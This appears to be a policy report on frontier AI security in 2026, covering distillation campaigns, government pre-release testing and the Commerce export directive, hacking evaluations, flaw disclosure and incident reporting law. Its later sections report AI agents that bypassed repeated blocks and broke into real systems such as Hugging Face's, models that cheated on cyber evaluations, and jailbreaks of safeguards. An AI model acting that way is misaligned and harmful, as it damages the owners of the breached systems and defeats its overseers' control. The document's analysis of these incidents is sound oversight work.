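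An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or threatened is a harder problem. Suppose a company of about 2,000 people has two such employees, and its monitoring flags both of them along with 5% of everyone else. Investigators then have about 102 suspects, 100 of them innocent. If an intelligence agency can tell the company that both work on a particular team of 40, the same monitoring leaves about four suspects, including the two agents.

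| Gap | What money can do | What needs government help |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people can read the weights | Remove access, require two approvals | Nothing |
| Weights could leave unnoticed | Limit and monitor outgoing data | Nothing |
| Recruited or threatened staff | Monitoring, investigators, support for staff who report pressure | Intelligence on the recruiters, checks against classified records, arrests |
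| Tampered equipment | Inspection, a choice of suppliers | Warnings about which supplier to avoid |
| Defences nobody has tested against a state | Commercial testers | Testers with a state's skills and tools |
| Ordinary offices and data centres | An isolated site, after several years of building | Advice on foreign surveillance, counter-intelligence around the site |

The company could probably get most of the way to level 4 by spending money. Without government help, it would remain exposed to an attack at the top of the scale and might not know that one had begun.

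### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation has produced the most public evidence of copying, because it leaves traces in the victim's customer records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax. OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks around the same time. Google's case involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

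In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to make nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). By September, Anthropic was giving much larger figures and accusing seven Chinese developers. It published totals for five of them, but the totals cover periods of different lengths, so the daily average is the fairer comparison.

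| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought recorded exchanges from data vendors, while MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, probably to record what customers sent and received.

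Anthropic reports that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to its model Claude in order to copy it. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person. A DeepSeek customer exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. If this is right, the two companies sent sensitive Chinese and Russian material to an American competitor.

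OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on September 30, as reported by Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### Replies from China

Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government rather than the accused companies. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the state-run newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

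China's commerce ministry called the September advisory groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had accused American firms of training their models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

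The charge of a double standard is partly fair. American developers trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing without asking. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, as Fortune (2026) pointed out when the company first complained. Developers also routinely distill their own models, or other developers' models with permission. But the ministry's reply doesn't address the fake identities and stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes, or the customers whose messages went abroad without their knowledge.

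Nobody outside the companies knows how much the copying helped. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central question. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) says that ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This is indirect evidence that copying helps, since he evidently expected it to.

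### The government's response and the companies' defences

The White House first responded with a memo in April. According to PC Gamer, the memo described industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, that used tens of thousands of accounts, and officials planned to share information with American developers and help them coordinate. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander". The September advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said they had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). That is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them, and an advisory imposes no penalties.

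Technical defences seem to have done more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99%. The company has made it harder to extract the reasoning Claude works through before answering, which is especially useful for training another model. The changes required some legitimate customers to update their software, and the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

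One company's defences can also drive copiers to another company's models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, its best generally available model, and gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company, which its staff thought had weaker protection. The government therefore has a good reason to help companies share what they learn, since they are competitors and each sees only its own customers.

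### Does weight security matter if open models are close behind?

Spending billions to guard the best AI models is largely pointless for abilities that open-weight models already have, because anyone can download those models. RAND wrote that once a developer has made a model public, there is no value in securing particular copies of it.

The argument is much weaker for new abilities. A new model can find software flaws, and a lead of a few months gives software companies time to fix them before criminals have a model that can find them too. A thief inside a company could also take an unreleased model, which may be well ahead of anything on sale. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use, so for now a rival that wants those abilities would have to steal the weights or develop its own.

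The gap between open and closed models also depends partly on security. If distillation helped Chinese developers keep up, better defences should widen the gap, so the present gap is a poor reason to give up on them. Protection should match the model. Level 5 protection would be a waste of money for a model that the public can nearly equal by downloading another.

### What closer ties with intelligence agencies would bring

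A government agency that helps guard a company's computers may learn what is on them. Hundreds of millions of people tell AI models about their health, work and politics, and those conversations may be stored on the same networks as the model weights. Anthropic's September report shows how much a developer can learn by reading what customers send, and the company says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. The NSA would have uses for footage from a Chinese military customer, but the same access could expose Americans. Because the agency both protects networks and spies on them, a company can't easily tell which job its advisers are doing.

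Secrecy would spread too. Employees with clearances can go to prison for revealing what they learn, so a researcher who saw a dangerous test result on a classified system might not be able to warn the public.

These dangers are serious, but some kinds of government help don't create them. The government can warn a company about a compromised supplier without getting customer data in return. An attack exercise can use a copy of the network that contains no conversations. The law could make CISA the usual point of contact, require a court order before any agency reads customers' messages, and protect employees who report safety problems to Congress.

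Companies' dependence on the government is harder to remove by law. A company that relied on the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, to warn it about Chinese spies would find it harder to refuse the Pentagon's contract terms, even if nobody threatened to withhold a warning.

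## Who tests a new model, and can the government stop its release?

The agencies that warn AI companies about spies also want to see new models early, because those spies could use a model that is good at hacking. In the United States, the agencies get early access only if the developer allows it, and no federal law requires approval before a release. But the government has forced a developer to withdraw models once, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic and the company switched off its two newest models for every customer.

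### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

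The 2024 agreements did not provide for publishing test results, and they left out the other frontier developers. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three of those developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

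CAISI's evaluators receive a model before its public release and can keep studying it afterward. They can test it on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies join in through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. This matters most for weapons, because an expert on nuclear design may need to ask a question whose correct answer is secret, and no company could grade the model's response. The developer gets feedback but doesn't have to use it to improve the model.

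By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. The figure appears to include models already on sale as well as unreleased ones. NIST didn't name the models or give any results in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell how often a test led a developer to change anything.

### Why testers want the safeguards off

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards. Customers will never use this version, but testing only the finished product can hide how much its safety depends on filters.

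Testing a model only with its safeguards on can hide how dangerous it would be without them. Two models might each complete 1 of 100 dangerous hacking tasks with safeguards on, but with safeguards off, one might complete 3 and the other 80. The first would be fairly harmless even if its safeguards failed completely. The second is safe only while its safeguards work, and someone who stole the model's weights could remove them.

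Testers also need to attack the safeguards, usually by looking for a jailbreak, a way of wording or structuring requests that gets past them. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one works only for a few. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, UK AISI and private testers attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), though the company expects that somebody eventually will.

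### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He signed a narrower version on June 2 (SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026)). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

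The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

The first is a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. Officials use it to set a threshold, and a model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might have to learn from the government how close its model is to the threshold.

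The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities strengthen their defences before criminals have the same tool. (A separate part of the order created a clearinghouse for software flaws.)

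The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be weeks before its public release. Many accounts get this wrong. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, for example, describes a review period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to partners on March 3 and to the public on April 14. Under the order, government access could start as early as February 1, more than ten weeks before the public release. On the mistaken reading, it would start on March 15, 12 days after the partners received the model. If a developer skips the partner stage, the order gives no date from which to count back.

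The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, however dangerous it was. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use that section to require a licence, but they keep any power they have under other laws.

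### How Commerce took two models offline

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive applied even to people living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said the only way to comply was to disable both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

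The government published neither the directive nor its reasons, so most of what is known comes from Anthropic. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. It said other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that withdrawing every model with this kind of weakness would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

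The directive's legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly, and these models had not been under export restrictions before. US export law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export, so the directive could apply inside Anthropic's own offices.

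The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The government can therefore stop a release, at least for a while, without a licensing law. It is unknown whether the directive would have survived a court challenge.

Cooperating with the government also doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid such an order. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch and still received one. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled the company out, since the Pentagon was already excluding it as a supply-chain risk. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that from a response to a genuine jailbreak report.

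### The August framework and the argument about licensing

The administration finished the voluntary framework on or close to schedule. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

The framework was still unpublished ten weeks later. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether a developer that takes part may still share its model with foreign governments. UK AISI's early access depends on such sharing. Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

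The case for that description is that a frontier developer needs things from the government. It may want federal contracts, export permission or warnings about spies, or it may want to avoid another letter like the one of June 12. These needs could give it a reason to agree when officials ask to see a model, even if the officials don't mention them. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, advised clients that taking part may become an industry norm. Another firm, Alston & Bird, expected the benchmark and framework to shape expectations about early government access. Once every competitor takes part, a company that declines will have to explain its decision to customers as well as officials.

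The administration denies that it is licensing AI models. The White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of them, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order partly supports this. A licence would require a developer to wait for a regulator's approval, whereas the order lets it release a model if officials say nothing and sets no penalty for not taking part. The government also has a reason to examine a model early, because it has to defend hospitals and power stations against whatever the model can do. The export directive was issued under a different law, and Commerce withdrew it in less than three weeks.

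Both sides are partly right. The framework is probably voluntary for a start-up with no government business, but for a company with large federal contracts and foreign customers, declining could be so expensive that the legal right to do so means little. Such a company also lacks the protection of a proper licence. A licensing law normally sets out the criteria in public, gives the regulator a deadline and lets the applicant appeal. An unpublished framework backed by private letters does none of this, so the present system may be harder on developers than a licence in some respects while protecting the public less reliably.

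The Congressional Research Service also raises practical doubts. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might set the threshold so that it misses a dangerous model, or 30 days might be too short. Developers that take part may face probing questions about their training data and network design, and agencies that collect the answers become a more attractive target for spies. The order also provided no new funding.

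### One model's path to release

An imaginary company has large federal contracts and a new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It plans to release the model to partners on March 3 and to the public on April 14. The table is based on the text of the order, and the real framework may add steps.

| Date | What happens | How the company could refuse | What refusal might cost |
|---|---|---|---|
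| January 11 | The company asks the government whether the model is covered | Say nothing | No penalty, but officials may learn of the model's abilities from the news |
| January 25 | The NSA director decides that the model is covered | It has no veto, but it can leave the process | The government's help with testing, and some goodwill |
| February 1 | Government access begins | Offer ten days, or none | Officials know less and may react more sharply to a later surprise |
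| February 8 | Testers ask for a version without safeguards | Supply only the version for customers | The tests say little about what a thief could do with the weights |
| March 3 | Trusted partners receive the model | Choose the partners without the government | A vulnerable utility that only officials know about may go without |
| April 5 | Officials ask for ten more days to repair a flaw the model found | Release on April 14 anyway | Nothing under the order, but possibly an export-control letter |

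The company has the most to lose at the last step. If the model would bring in $20 million a day and delayed sales count as lost, waiting ten days would cost $200 million, and an 18-day suspension, like Anthropic's, would cost $360 million. A company that considered only those sales would agree to wait only if it thought the chance of a suspension was above about 56%. But if a suspension would also drive away customers worth another $1 billion, its total cost would be $1.36 billion, and the company should agree to wait if the chance is above about 15%.

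Once the government has suspended a model, it can influence a company's decisions without making a threat, because the company doesn't know whether the government will do it again. That uncertainty may also lead the company to accept a request that has little to do with safety.

When a developer calculates whether to release a model, it leaves out the harm to everyone else. This is the argument for letting someone else decide, provided the decision is based on a good test.

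### What a good test can show

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published the results of a test in which three OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had built. UK AISI is a research organisation that depends on developers' cooperation, and OpenAI gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

Designers planted a weakness in earlier simulations of this kind, so a model only had to find it. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of these earlier simulations, in which the model attacks a small, poorly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted weakness, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed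 the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models did original security research, testing their own guesses about where the network was weak and writing or fixing software when they needed it. No earlier model had worked this way in the institute's simulations. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", a threshold in its safety policy.

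Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time. The larger uncertainty is whether the model would succeed against other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so a customer of the public version could not simply repeat the attack. A setup error also gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026), and no security team was watching the network. The lack of defenders weakens the result more than the head start does, because real attackers often begin with a stolen password. An alert team might notice an intruder within 15 hours,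 but this test could not show whether it would.

Without waiting for better evidence, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

Irregular, a private evaluator, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough or that there were few challenges.

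All such tests share two problems. In July, UK AISI reported finding cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached its answer as well as whether it did. The institute has also found that models score higher when given more computing power, so an evaluator with a small budget may underestimate what a model could do for a determined attacker who can spend more.

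UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from November 10 to 13, and a dozen runs at the median price cost only about $2,000. Building the network for the test had taken five months. Testers who already have a hard enough test may therefore need only a week of the 30-day limit, while those who don't could hardly build one in that time. OpenAI released the model in the second half of November, and the results became public about two weeks later. Even if they had been very alarming, the company would still have decided whether to release the model.

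### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by December 4.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on approval, because a developer would need the regulator's consent before releasing an advanced model. This differs from a power to block mainly when the regulator is slow or unsure, since the model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it. A regulator short of expert staff would therefore delay harmless models if its approval were required, but miss dangerous ones if it only had the power to block them.

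Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. That leaves room for the rules to change as models do, which matters when the best test available in April is too easy by December. But a developer may not know in advance what it must do to avoid a block.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see how staff use a model before any release, which they could not necessarily do under the June order or an approval rule. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent broke into a stranger's network while doing an ordinary task, the victim could seek compensation from the developer. It is less clear whether the draft would help a victim whose attacker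 had deliberately misused the model.

The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. By comparison, the best results in UK AISI's tests went from a small, weakly defended network to a hardened one in less than eight months.

Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has a commercial as well as a public interest in this, since a published process would give it some protection against another letter like the one it received on a Friday evening. Opponents of the bills can argue that a new regulator would have the same incentives to be cautious as any other licensing body, and that a rule for American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones.

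Open-weight models limit what blocking a release can achieve. UK AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, blocking an American model keeps its hacking ability from most criminals for about half a year, which helps only if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities.

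### The European Union's binding duties

The EU already has a binding law on frontier models, though it doesn't require approval before release either. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

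The developer does most of this testing itself or hires someone to do it. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

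The EU and the United States also use different criteria to decide which models to cover. The EU sets a threshold for computing power, though the Commission can add models below it. Developers can read the rule and easily check whether it applies to them, but computing power is only loosely related to danger. The American benchmark is more relevant because it measures hacking ability directly, but its threshold is secret and it doesn't cover other dangers.

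American companies that offer models in the EU have these duties whatever Congress decides. They can avoid the duties by not offering a model there, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a model that handles both text and images, blaming unpredictable regulation.

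## Who acts when a model finds a security flaw or breaks into a system?

When a model finds a security flaw or breaks into a system, its developer usually has to act first, because it can stop the model and read the logs. The maker of the flawed software has to fix it, and the owner of a breached system has to find out what the model changed. The US government can warn other victims and foreign governments, but as of early December 2026, no federal law clearly required developers to tell it about the flaw or the break-in.

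### Disclosing a flaw in stages

Some software flaws let an outsider read private data or take control of a machine. Security researchers who find one normally follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure.

1. The researcher finds a possible flaw.
2. The researcher confirms it, since many apparent flaws turn out to be harmless.
3. The researcher tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws, normally allows 90 days.
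4. The maker writes a repair, called a patch, tests it and sends it to users.
5. The researcher publishes the details, ideally after most users have installed the patch.

Secrecy keeps the flaw from criminals in the meantime, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report. Users are often the slowest to act. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the NSA had been using for spying. Two months later the WannaCry worm spread through computers that still lacked the patch and disrupted hospitals across England.

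The procedure is designed for flaws that arrive slowly. Suppose a model finds 400 real flaws in a free program, and the three volunteers who maintain it can repair five a week. After 90 days they will have repaired about 64. The finder must then publish 336 unrepaired flaws or keep them secret for more than a year longer, while other people's models may find the same ones. Each patch also increases the risk to users who haven't installed it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that AI models have turned some flaws into working attacks far faster than people could.

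### Mythos Preview and the clearinghouse

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws, so in April 2026 Anthropic initially gave access only to a small group of companies that run critical infrastructure. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the companies reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software, which allowed its makers to repair them before the details became public.

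That is a promising result, but the number of flaws found is little evidence of how many users are now safer. The arrangement also let a private company decide whose systems to protect first. A large bank can use such a model well, but a rural hospital may have no one to run it. The head start is short because open-weight models catch up within months.

The June 2 executive order that introduced voluntary testing of models before release also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to do some of this work publicly. The Treasury had to set it up by July 2, working with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) describes its job as coordinating AI-assisted scans for flaws, validating the findings, and managing how flaws are disclosed and patches distributed. Companies take part voluntarily.

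A clearinghouse could save the three volunteers much time by removing duplicate and mistaken reports and identifying the most urgent flaws, but somebody would still have to write the patches. The order directed the White House budget office to see whether existing grants could go to developers of AI tools that detect flaws. Those grants would pay for finding more flaws.

The NSA's role creates a conflict of interest because the agency also uses unreported flaws to spy. A group of US agencies decides which flaws the government will disclose and which it will keep secret, under rules the White House published in 2017. A company that gives the NSA an unpatched flaw would want a promise that the agency won't use it before it is patched. The similar problem in China is stronger, because since 2021 the country has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within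 two days. Microsoft has linked that rule to Chinese state hackers' increased use of undisclosed flaws.

The administration does not appear to have published any results from the clearinghouse by early December, so it is unclear how many flaws it has handled.

### The lattice cryptography results

A weakness in cryptography can be harder to repair than a software flaw because it may lie in the mathematics, which no single company can patch. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions and is meant to replace older systems that a large quantum computer could break. In 2024 NIST made two lattice systems US standards: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

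Of the four papers, one described a new attack and three supported the security of some kinds of lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). A computer had checked the proofs, so reviewers could focus on what the results meant for systems in use.

The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. If the number of steps were *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, for example, a problem of size 1,024 would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰²⁴. Even 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be impractical. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody is known to have built.

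The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new generation of cryptography. This makes sense because a large quantum computer would certainly break the older systems, and spies can store encrypted messages now to read later. On December 3 NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

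The assessment came out no later than the day after the papers, so the panel had probably seen the work in advance. In effect, the panel completed the second step of coordinated disclosure, confirming how serious the problem was, before anyone had to react to a headline about broken encryption. Publication was also fairly safe, since the attack threatened no standard in use and other cryptographers can now try to improve it or find its limits.

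Other discoveries from around the same time remain secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency said they concern cryptography now in use and are separate from the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) links the NSA's call for "immediate" action to disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

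Officials and companies have a good reason to withhold the details of a weakness in cryptography that people already rely on, because replacing that cryptography across millions of devices takes years and an attacker could use the details at once. But organisations then have to pay for an urgent upgrade on the word of a few officials and companies, and independent cryptographers can't check how urgent it is.

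### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents also entered real computer systems without permission in 2026, mostly while developers or outside testers were measuring how well the agents could hack. In the most serious known case, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

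Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion itself. In a public notice on July 16, the company said it did not yet know which model was responsible, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were to blame, and it said so publicly a day later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

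OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true only in that the team eventually traced it. OpenAI did tell the software's maker about the flaw its agents had exploited.

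The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer told those affected | When the public learned |
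|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mainly July 8–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | By July 21 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, by July 24 | July 27, though it could not reach one at first | July 30 |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | OpenAI | A month after discovering it | September |
| False homicide tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic, late September | Early October | October 9 |
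| Practice visa applications sent to the real State Department site | May and August | Anthropic, late September | October 8 | October 9 |

AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* records that in the Australian incident, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine, not taking part in a hacking test, when it bypassed repeated blocks and entered nonpublic parts of the portal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI eventually sent a warning to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

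Outside testers make it harder to decide who should report an incident. Anthropic traced its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the evaluator that built the tests, about whether the model could reach the internet. It later put the number of incidents at four, all in Irregular's tests. On August 4, UK AISI, a government tester, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online after the institute deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting harm.

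Most of the break-ins did not expose personal data. But an agent that enters a foreign government's computers can look like a spy, and that government may retaliate before the developer finishes investigating. This danger is one reason the United States and China agreed to use a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

### What the law requires

American reporting duties come mainly from the states. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois will set a usual limit of 72 hours from the beginning of 2027. All three laws define a reportable incident in essentially the same narrow way, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in so far has clearly met the definition. In California, for example, a loss of control over a model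 counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not.

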